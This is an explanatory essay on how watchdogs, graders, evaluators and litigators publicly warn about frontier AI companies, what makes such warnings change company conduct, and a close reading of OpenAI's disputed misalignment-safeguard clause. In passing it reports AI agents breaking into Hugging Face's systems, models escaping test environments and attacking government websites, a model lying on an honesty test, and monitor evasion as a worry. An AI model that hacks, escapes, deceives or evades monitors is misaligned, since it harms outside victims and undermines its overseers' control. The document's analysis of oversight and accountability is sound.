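# Public warnings about frontier AI companies: who issues them, whether they change company conduct, and what they risk

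## Who warns the public about frontier AI companies, and what counts as reckless?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Frontier developers publish safety promises, and a small number of outside organisations, some with only one or a few employees, compare those promises with what the companies later do. A public warning is a published charge by one of these organisations that a named developer is acting unsafely. Usually the charge is that the company broke a safety promise, released a model too soon or is racing its rivals without enough care.

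In a fairly typical case from September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times that year. Since January 2026 the law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish rules for their own safety work and follow them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had promised in May to place every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The company released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and gave no tiers for any of them.

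OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models under a different set of its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the framework's highest level. The Midas Project objected that the framework includes no assessment of loss of control. They disagree about which document binds OpenAI and what that document requires, a question the Midas Project could raise without inside information. Its charge is an allegation, and the state of California has its own powers to decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

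### From general statements to named companies

The best-known statements of 2023 accused nobody in particular. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement, which Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* quotes in full. Its signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the statement, which makes no claim about how OpenAI or anyone else behaves.

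In June 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees publicly accused the company of a culture of recklessness and secrecy. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, a reprint of a New York Times article, names five former employees in the group: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Ziegler. Several current employees endorsed the group's open letter anonymously because, Kokotajlo said, they feared retaliation. One current and one former employee of Google DeepMind also signed. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid departing staff to criticise them, to let employees raise safety concerns anonymously, and to "support a culture of open criticism".

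The sharper language came in interviews. Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said the company was "recklessly racing" to be first to build artificial general intelligence, a program that can do anything a human can. He had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement clause, which put at risk equity he valued at about $1.7 million. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". After an earlier news report about the clauses, it had already said it would drop them from its standard paperwork and release former employees from them.

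Employees' disclosures can rest on inside knowledge that the public cannot check. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. No outsider could have known to look for this, but Microsoft disputed his account in the same article, and readers had no way to settle the matter. Outside organisations see much less, but the public can usually check what they see. Employees also issue general statements. In July 2026, more than 1,000 staff of frontier companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, which suggests that the petition was not an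 accusation against his company.

Outside groups had meanwhile begun to assess individual developers. In April 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a site that scored several companies. The Midas Project started work that summer, and the Future of Life Institute graded six companies in November. In April 2025 Stein-Perlman reviewed OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework in *AI Lab Watch* and called it "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". Once SB 53 took effect, a developer that broke its promises could also be breaking the law. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of this in February 2026 over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and Fortune (2026) reported that the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode had publicly rejected OpenAI's defence.

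Regulators became involved later, with powers that none of these groups has. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. These actions are an inquiry and a set of claims, not findings. A regulator makes a finding only after the company has had to produce evidence and has had a chance to contest it, and the finding can lead to a penalty, which a public warning cannot impose.

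### Frameworks, system cards and pause pledges

Many accusations come from comparing a developer's safety framework with its system cards. A safety framework is a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company defines levels of risk, tests its models against them, and commits to stronger protections once a model crosses a threshold. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the safety report that a developer publishes with a particular model. It records what the company did, so outsiders can check it for the steps the company promised in its framework.

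At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major US developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow such frameworks, according to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. SB 53 then made this a legal duty for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Their frameworks must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous cyberattacks and escape from human control, and how it protects its models from theft (Fortune, 2026). But the choice of rules is still "totally up to" the companies, the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini.

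The most demanding promise is a pause pledge, in which a developer commits to stop training or release if its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic's policy contained one until February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped it. Gallagher gives two explanations from within the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, argued that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

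This case is awkward for a watchdog because a company that openly withdraws a promise has not broken it. Gallagher complains that the law permits this. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which has risk tiers but, on Gallagher's reading, attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its detailed commitments in its voluntary policy, where it could still revise them.

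### What each kind of organisation can see

Watchdogs work from public documents, and they can be very small. The Midas Project reported in an early funding application that it had one full-time employee and had run for its first months on less than $25,000. Its first campaign pressed an AI coding startup to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The startup responded with an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for customers and was much less than the campaign had asked for. AI Lab Watch was even smaller at its launch. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me".

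Some organizations grade AI developers by scoring several of them on the same indicators. The Future of Life Institute publishes the *AI Safety Index*, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies manage risk. Graders start from public material but may ask companies for more. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) combined published documents with companies' answers to a survey.

Evaluators need AI companies' permission to get inside access. METR measures what AI systems can do and assesses the risks they pose, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that cannot be trusted. The deepest access so far may be an arrangement that Anthropic announced in October 2026. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, describes six METR staff with company hardware, office space and internal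 tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand and decides what falls into them, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says that greater access let it state a limit on present risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR also considers repeated assessment of a whole company much more promising than a report on one model at release for addressing the danger that AI systems pursue unintended aims. If that is right, a watchdog that can read only system cards lacks much of the relevant information.

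Advocacy groups campaign for laws or for changes in how AI is developed, and accusing a company is one of several methods they use. Encode, which Fortune (2025) described as a three-person policy nonprofit, had worked on SB 53 before it criticised OpenAI under that law. PauseAI organises protests calling for a halt to training the most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety does research as well as advocacy. None of these groups needs inside access to AI companies for this work.

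Litigators take their accusations to court, where they may obtain internal documents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which the commercial litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, says it works through US courts and public advocacy, mainly on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. It also runs a fund for the legal costs of AI whistleblowers, according to AIWI's *LASST* page. In 2026 it sued OpenAI over a test that July in which the company's AI agents broke into the computer systems of another firm, Hugging Face. LASST put the number of agents at roughly 700, the figure METR and Redwood Research had reported, so a group without access could use evaluators' findings. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

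Many of these organisations have funding ties. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists grants recommended to one funder, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Seven of the recipients appear in the table, and together they account for just under $3 million of the $34.33 million round.

| Organisation | Kind | Recommended in 2025 | Part that depends on matching donations |
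|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Advocacy | $772,000 | none |
| METR | Evaluator | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| Encode | Advocacy | $516,000 | none |
| AI Lab Watch | Watchdog | $371,000 | none |
| SaferAI | Grader | $311,000 | $111,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Advocacy | $289,000 | none |
| LASST | Litigator | $150,000 | $50,000 |

Tallinn also appears under the Future of Life Institute among the participants in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), and Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel that grades companies. These ties make agreement among several of these groups weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be, though they don't make any charge false. Some money comes from the industry's side. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, includes Apollo Research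 in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Midas Project says it accepts no contributions from companies in the industries it monitors or from their leaders.

### Three meanings of "reckless"

A critic who calls a developer reckless may mean that it broke its own rules, that it does worse than its rivals, or that it is taking a risk nobody should take. Each claim requires different evidence and a different reply.

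The easiest charge to document is that a company broke its own rules. Gallagher describes a framework, published by xAI in August 2025, in which the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The Midas Project needed only the rule, the score and the two dates to make the charge. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher thinks coding models are more dangerous, because they often act on their own, which makes loss of control a greater worry. Other companies have given similar replies. When the Midas Project asked Google about new risk evaluations for an upgraded reasoning mode, Google said that the evaluations of the underlying older model covered it, and later that it had run additional ones. Such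 replies are mostly about what a rule covers, and an outsider who knows only the public text cannot easily refute them.

The charge also unfortunately favors developers that promise nothing, because it applies only to companies that have written down commitments definite enough to break. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, for instance, have published no safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute.

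Comparison with rivals also catches those companies. In the institute's July 2026 grading, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, while Meta climbed from sixth to fourth. To support a charge of this kind, a grader must ask every company the same questions and have a defensible way of weighing the answers. The company can supply missing information, point to changes made after the evidence cutoff (June 3 in this case), or dispute the weights, which the seven reviewers chose at their own discretion. It can also improve. A ranking can miss a decline across the industry, because every company can get worse without any of them losing its place. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and those four hold the top four places.

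Some critics consider all frontier AI development too dangerous, whatever a company's safety record or ranking. In November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Their evidence is largely the executives' own statements. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's 2025 suggestion that there is a 25 percent chance AI development leads to disaster. The plaintiffs also cite recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked government websites. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* quotes their argument that no other industry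 may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable".

This charge requires a judgement about how large the risk is and whether anyone can control it, which can't be settled by reading a system card. A company can dispute the estimate, argue that its safeguards are good enough, or accept much of the worry but say that the remedy has to cover everyone. OpenAI responded in roughly this last way when Florida asked a court to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. It said that it had paused training of its most capable models, and it called for rules for the entire industry, "not just one company". Kaplan makes the same argument in defending Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge. The nonprofits have weakened that argument by suing five developers together, though a Californian court order against those five would still leave DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud free to carry on.

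## How could a public warning change what a company does?

A watchdog cannot punish a frontier developer, so its warning changes what the company does only if it persuades someone the company depends on to act. Researchers call this kind of pressure "private politics", a term the Stanford economist David Baron introduced. His *Going Head to Head* (2003) describes a contest in which activists try to force a company to change its practices without relying on lawmaking or law enforcement. One of his examples is Greenpeace's boycott of Coca-Cola before the 2000 Sydney Olympics over refrigerant gases in the company's dispensing machines, which Greenpeace said contributed to global warming. Rather than lobby for a ban, Greenpeace designed a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap and asked the public to paste it on the machines. Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using the gases by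 the 2004 Games.

Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, attributes an activist's influence to the possibility that the public will support the cause. That possibility can be enough to make a company change. According to Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, the Rainforest Action Network prepared advertisements against the home-improvement chain Lowe's over timber from old-growth forests, and Lowe's gave in before any of them ran. Such concessions make activists' influence hard to measure. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail, but a count of boycotts misses the companies that changed early to avoid one.

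### Who has to hear the warning

Staff can withhold their work, and a few at frontier developers are very hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that pay for the most sought-after researchers has reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised the group.

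The value of an outside warning is less obvious for staff, who already know more than the watchdog does. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". "It's what we've all been saying," one colleague wrote in a staff group chat, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Key staff who remained at Anthropic then publicly endorsed his view. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) singled out this endorsement as the difference from earlier resignations. Coxon had told his colleagues nothing new about the danger, but each of them could now see that others were willing to speak. An outside organisation can give staff more practical help by documenting which promises the company broke. A new group, the Coalition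 of Concerned AI Staff, could use such a list because it wants to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". A warning may well sway recruits more than staff, because recruits know less and haven't yet tied their income to the company.

Three things weaken this channel. First, employers can fire people. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and Curi took this as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent had limits. Second, employees who own shares lose money if they damage the company. Third, when the most worried people resign, they leave the decisions to colleagues who worry less. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the coalition, asked those who remained in their jobs to consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

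A public warning could lead customers to leave. Baron considers companies most exposed when they sell to consumers who can easily switch brands, and his strongest example is Shell. In 1995 Shell UK planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the North Sea. Greenpeace activists occupied it, accompanied by journalists, German drivers boycotted Shell's petrol stations, and sales there fell by 20 to 30 percent. Shell abandoned the plan in June. Cancelling a chatbot subscription is about as easy as driving to another petrol station. But drivers could switch to a company that wasn't sinking a platform, whereas a customer who leaves one frontier developer because it is racing will probably end up with another that is racing too. A business that has built its own software around a developer's models also has to pay to move. The danger also falls on everybody, so a customer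 who leaves bears all the inconvenience and gets only a tiny share of any benefit.

Activists have got around some of these obstacles by putting pressure on a company's customers. RAN couldn't easily hurt the logging company Boise Cascade, which had no public image to protect, so it pressed the copy-shop chain Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's to stop buying old-growth products. Facing the loss of part of its market, Boise Cascade agreed to stop logging in old-growth forests. In AI, the equivalent customer would be a bank or hospital group that buys a developer's models and has its own reputation to protect.

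Investors can respond to a warning by refusing to fund a company or by demanding a higher return. Baron and Diermeier note that a campaign can raise a company's cost of capital just by making its future less certain. When The Irish Times reported on the staff revolt, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, which gave them a reason to avoid alarming potential buyers. But investors profit from speed and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. An activist proposal that BP phase out oil and gas production won 7 percent of the shareholder vote. A warning probably influences investors most when it implies an ordinary business loss, such as a lawsuit or a forced delay. The OpenAI investor who spoke to Curi, for example, was worried about losing researchers.

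Lawmakers and regulators can impose reporting duties and penalties, and can compel a company to produce documents. After Coxon's resignation, members of Congress from both sides, including Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, called for investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna proposed a federal AI agency. The prospect of a law can affect a company before it passes. Curi's sources said that AI executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it instead of simply resisting. This can also weaken a warning's effect, since a company can publicly support a bill that it has helped to soften. Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace, complained that lobbying governments "takes forever and can easily be counter-lobbied by corporations". Few legislatures could have kept pace with OpenAI's releases in the summer of 2026.

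Rivals matter because they can win the customers and recruits that a criticised company loses, and because critics judge the company against the standard its rivals set. *Announcing The Midas Project* proposed to draw attention to the least responsible AI companies and call on them to catch up with the industry standard. This works only if the better companies' standard is worth catching up with. Many people hoped that developers would compete on safety to win talent and public trust, but after grading their policies, Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, wrote that he saw little urgency or rigour.

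A company that gives in also has a reason to press its competitors to do the same. After Citigroup gave in to RAN over its financing of environmentally damaging projects, RAN's next targets were two rival banks, JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America. Citigroup's chief executive volunteered to phone both of them and press for the same change. Similarly, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees in September 2026 that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. But companies fear that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law, and Chinese developers could gain ground while American companies waited.

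Safety staff can also use outside criticism in internal arguments, even if they never threaten to leave. If an executive wants to skip a test, staff can point out that outsiders will notice. Something similar happened at Shell, where worker representatives on the supervisory board of its German subsidiary expressed "concern and outrage" at the Brent Spar plan about a month before Shell dropped it.

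In a related pattern that sociologists call the radical flank effect, an aggressive group makes a moderate one look like a better partner. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, tested it in an online experiment with a confrontational activist and a cooperative one. The more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more participants offered for a deal with the cooperative one. Because the experiment involved two activists, it is only suggestive evidence about a company's own safety team. Executives may suspect that employees who cite a watchdog have briefed it. Watchdogs can also be wrong. Greenpeace estimated that the Brent Spar held 5,000 tons of oil sludge, while Shell's figure was about 100, and Greenpeace later admitted its error and apologised. An employee who had relied on Greenpeace's figure in a meeting would have found it harder to persuade colleagues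 at the next one.

### When complying costs less than ignoring the warning

Baron and Diermeier describe a campaign as an offer made up of a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The company concedes if the reward and the avoided harm together are at least as large as the profit it would give up.

AI watchdogs have few rewards to offer beyond praise, and they cannot be sure of doing any harm. Leaving out the reward and allowing for that uncertainty gives a simpler rule, under which a company complies when

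q × L > C

Here q is the chance that ignoring the warning causes a loss, L is the size of that loss and C is the cost of complying. Baron and Diermeier make a similar adjustment in a footnote, for an activist who may fail to raise the money for a campaign.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a watchdog accuses a developer of releasing a model without a safety report. The company estimates a 10 percent chance (q = 0.1) that the accusation will lead researchers to leave and customers to cancel contracts, at a loss of $50 million (L). Its expected loss is $5 million. If writing the report costs $0.5 million, the company should publish it, and that would be true even if the chance of a loss were only 2 percent. Now suppose that the watchdog wants the company to hold the model back for 14 days, at a cost of $20 million a day, or $280 million in total. The company will refuse, and would do so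 even if the $50 million loss were certain. An expected loss of $5 million justifies a delay of at most six hours. If the chance of a loss stayed at 10 percent, the loss would have to exceed $2.8 billion to justify the full two weeks.

Companies will probably be fairly willing to respond to a public warning by publishing a missing report, explaining a test or rewording a policy, but much less willing to delay a model. Campaigns elsewhere have also found expensive changes harder to win. Democracy Journal's *Corporate Social Irresponsibility* observed that pressure on Wal-Mart had left its wages unchanged, its benefits restrictive and its workforce without a union.

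The record of successes will exaggerate this pattern somewhat, because critics consider the company's costs when they choose their demands. If a watchdog mostly asks for documents, most of what it wins will be documents. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, the activist's demand is inversely proportional to the square of the company's cost per unit of change, so doubling that cost cuts the demand to a quarter.

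How much a company loses by delaying (C) also depends on what other companies do. If all the leading developers wait for the same two weeks, each loses much less than it would by waiting alone. This may explain why Altman was willing to slow down alongside other developers. Competition also pushes the other way by making L larger, because a company that loses a few key researchers to a close rival may lose its lead. Nobody outside the companies knows these numbers well enough to say which effect is bigger, and executives may not know either.

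The rule also assumes that complying removes the danger of a loss, which it often won't. If publishing the report only cuts the chance from 10 percent to 9.5 percent, because other critics remain unsatisfied, the company saves $0.25 million in expected losses, less than the $0.5 million the report costs. The rule also leaves out conviction. Baron and Diermeier allow for companies that refuse on principle whatever the cost, and an executive who thinks the critics are right may comply even when doing so costs more than it saves.

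### Could warnings teach companies to promise less?

The Rainforest Action Network chose Ford over General Motors as the American carmaker to press about climate change, although GM had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had a single prominent brand, a chairman who sympathised with environmentalists and the lowest fleet fuel economy of the American carmakers. It had also pledged to raise the fuel economy of its SUVs by 25 percent by 2005, then announced that it would miss the goal. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the companies most likely to give way attract the harshest campaigns, so a reputation for stubbornness helps protect a company.

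A frontier developer could conclude that precise promises are a liability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accusation would cost the company $50 million, and that the chance of one is 10 percent with a precise rule and 1 percent with a vague one. The expected losses are $5 million and $0.5 million, so the company does better to be vague unless precision is worth at least $4.5 million to it in trust, recruitment or safer models. It has a similar incentive not to disclose incidents or publish embarrassing test results. Johnston himself has written that campaigns can "warp incentives in the wrong ways".

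Baron and Diermeier identify a related difficulty, which economists call a hold-up problem. A company might consider improving voluntarily so that activists will leave it alone. If the activists are free to campaign anyway, they can treat the improvement as the new starting point and, in the worked example, raise their demand by the same amount. The company foresees this and doesn't improve. If activists can credibly promise restraint, the company can avoid a campaign by making less than half the change they would otherwise have demanded. But frontier developers face many critics, and one group's restraint doesn't bind the others.

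It is hard to tell how much of this has happened in AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a retreat across the industry. This is consistent with the objection, but competition could also explain it. Anthropic's chief scientist blamed competition when the company dropped its pause pledge.

The best reply is that a promise nobody checks can do harm, because lawmakers and the public may rely on it. If criticism leads a company to withdraw a promise it was never going to keep, they at least learn not to count on it. Promises also give critics leverage. BP made itself an easier target by advertising its concern for the environment, which a Greenpeace campaigner said gave the group "the impetus to push them". In 2002 BP left the lobbying group that was campaigning to open an Alaskan wildlife refuge to drilling.

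Critics and lawmakers can also penalise companies for staying silent. Companies lose marks on scorecards for what they fail to publish. SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework, so they cannot avoid criticism by having none, though they can still adopt a less substantial one. The objection applies more strongly to incident reports, because a company can avoid criticism by not reporting. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for investigative powers and mandatory incident reporting, which would make failing to report an offence.

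Where disclosure is voluntary, a lot depends on the critics' restraint. They can criticise a company less harshly for a failure it reports than for one it hides, and say beforehand that they will. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, found that campaigns typically benefit society when the company cares intensely about its reputation, the harm is large and the activist is not excessively "passionate". Frontier AI plausibly meets the condition that the harm is large. Restraint is harder to secure, because an organisation that depends on donations may need attention. The reply therefore seems strong for promises that the law requires and weaker for pause pledges and candid incident reports, which companies can stop offering.

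### Five tests of whether a warning caused a change

A company may change after a warning for other reasons. Five tests help to show whether the warning caused the change, and the Brent Spar is a good case to try them on because it passes most of them.

Timing is the first test of whether a warning changed what a company did, since a cause has to precede its effect. Greenpeace occupied the platform on 30 April 1995, the boycott peaked in June and Shell gave way that month. The relevant date is when the company learned of the criticism, which may be well before publication, as with Lowe's, which changed before the public had seen anything.

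The change should also match the demand. Greenpeace wanted Shell not to sink the platform, and Shell agreed not to. If a watchdog asks a company to delay a model and the company instead publishes a blog post about safety, the match is poor, even if the post appears the next day.

If a company says critics caused it to change course, that deserves some weight, and more than a denial would, because admitting that pressure works invites more of it. What the company said before the change can be better evidence. Shell Germany's chairman had argued that, according to studies, sinking was the best option for the environment, so a sudden technical change of mind is unlikely to explain the reversal.

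Ruling out other causes is usually the hardest part of showing that a warning changed a company's conduct. During the Shell boycott, sales fell and the German economics minister joined in. Both resulted from the campaign, so they were part of how the warning worked. A new law, an accident or a rival's decision would have been a separate cause.

Finally, the change should last after attention moves on. Soon after Shell gave way, an article in *Nature* concluded that sinking the platform would probably have had a minimal effect on the environment. Shell kept to its decision anyway, and the Brent Spar became part of a quay in Norway. The campaign clearly changed what Shell did, though it probably did little for the sea.

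OpenAI's shift on regulation is harder to judge. Employees told Curi that they had helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and it had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. In October it was too early to know whether the new position would last. The timing and substance of the shift fit the employees' account reasonably well, but political backlash and the safety incidents of summer 2026 could each have produced the same result. OpenAI's spokesperson credited neither staff nor outside critics, and said that the rapid advance of the company's technology ultimately drove its positions. Staff pressure probably contributed, since the people who applied it describe what they did. The evidence that outside warnings contributed is weaker, because they would have had to influence staff or lawmakers, and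 Curi's account doesn't show that they did.

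## What happens when a watchdog says a company broke its own safety rules?

The Midas Project runs a dashboard called Watchtower, which records changes to frontier developers' safety policies and cases in which the group believes developers have violated them. Gallagher, writing for the group, accuses OpenAI and Google of evading their own rules, xAI of ignoring its rules and Anthropic of changing its own. No independent body settles such disputes before a model is released. The outcome often depends on how people interpret a few words the company itself wrote, as in the dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026.

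### The clause on misalignment safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and stop outside users from misusing it. Before using the model on a large scale inside the company, it must also have safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The worry is that a model good at hacking could break out of its test environment or get around the systems that monitor it.

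In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. The model had met OpenAI's thresholds on three sets of hacking tests. In one set, a series of attacks on simulated networks, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High but could not rule it out. Sam Altman was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

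Most of the safeguards OpenAI described were aimed at outside users. For its own use of the model, OpenAI relied mainly on monitoring that reviewed the model's actions afterwards. It conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks", the document in which it is supposed to show that its protections are good enough.

OpenAI then wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and might give the impression that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed misalignment safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for a serious cyberattack. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

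The Midas Project made its accusation within days. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's case on 10 February. The group argued that the rating had triggered the requirement and that OpenAI appeared not to have met it. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an older and less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of completing tasks alone. The group added that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release.

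OpenAI answered that the model had gone through its full testing process and had shown no long-range autonomy, according to "proxy evaluations" and the judgement of its own experts. The company said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, sided with the Midas Project and wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

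### Which reading does the text support?

The framework has a table with columns for the threshold, the risk and the required safeguards. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". That requirement contains nothing about autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", is in the risk column. It is decent evidence that OpenAI was thinking of autonomous models when it wrote the rule, but a statement of why a rule exists doesn't normally limit when it applies.

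A second passage makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. Elsewhere the framework has an entry for long-range autonomy, under which a model with that ability needs a misalignment safeguards report if it is High in any of the three areas. If the cybersecurity clause also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little. (The entry is headed "Potential response", so it is perhaps less firm than the clause in dispute.)

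I think OpenAI had a better argument than the one it used. According to an appendix to the framework, one way to show that safeguards against misalignment are sufficient is to show that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI could have accepted that the clause applied and said it had complied in this way.

But OpenAI would then have needed evidence about the model's long-range autonomy. The appendix suggests tests of this ability, and OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations" of it. The available evidence was mixed. The security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and executing multi-stage attacks, and that in other tests it often gave up or asked for hints against instructions. However, OpenAI thought the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers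 saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

The two readings differ mainly in what OpenAI may do when nobody knows how autonomous a model is. The Midas Project reads the rules as requiring OpenAI to establish that the model isn't autonomous before using it widely, while OpenAI reads them as allowing it to go ahead until someone finds evidence that the model is autonomous. OpenAI had taken the cautious approach to hacking ability, assuming the worst because it couldn't rule it out, but it took the opposite approach to autonomy.

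The Midas Project's reading fits the text better than OpenAI's does. OpenAI may still be sincere about what it intended, and at least one careful reader was unsure about the clause long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on AI Lab Watch from when the framework was new, said that high cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

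### What California and OpenAI did next

In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By mid-November it had announced no decision on whether the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke SB 53.

In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Tyler Johnston renewed the charge in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). He said OpenAI had rejected the February warning by arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". If the models worked without direction for days, as reported, even OpenAI's own reading of the clause required misalignment safeguards.

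The attack closely resembled the danger the clause describes. It doesn't prove the February charge, because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, both newer than GPT-5.3-Codex. But it makes the Midas Project's concern about weak internal safeguards look well founded.

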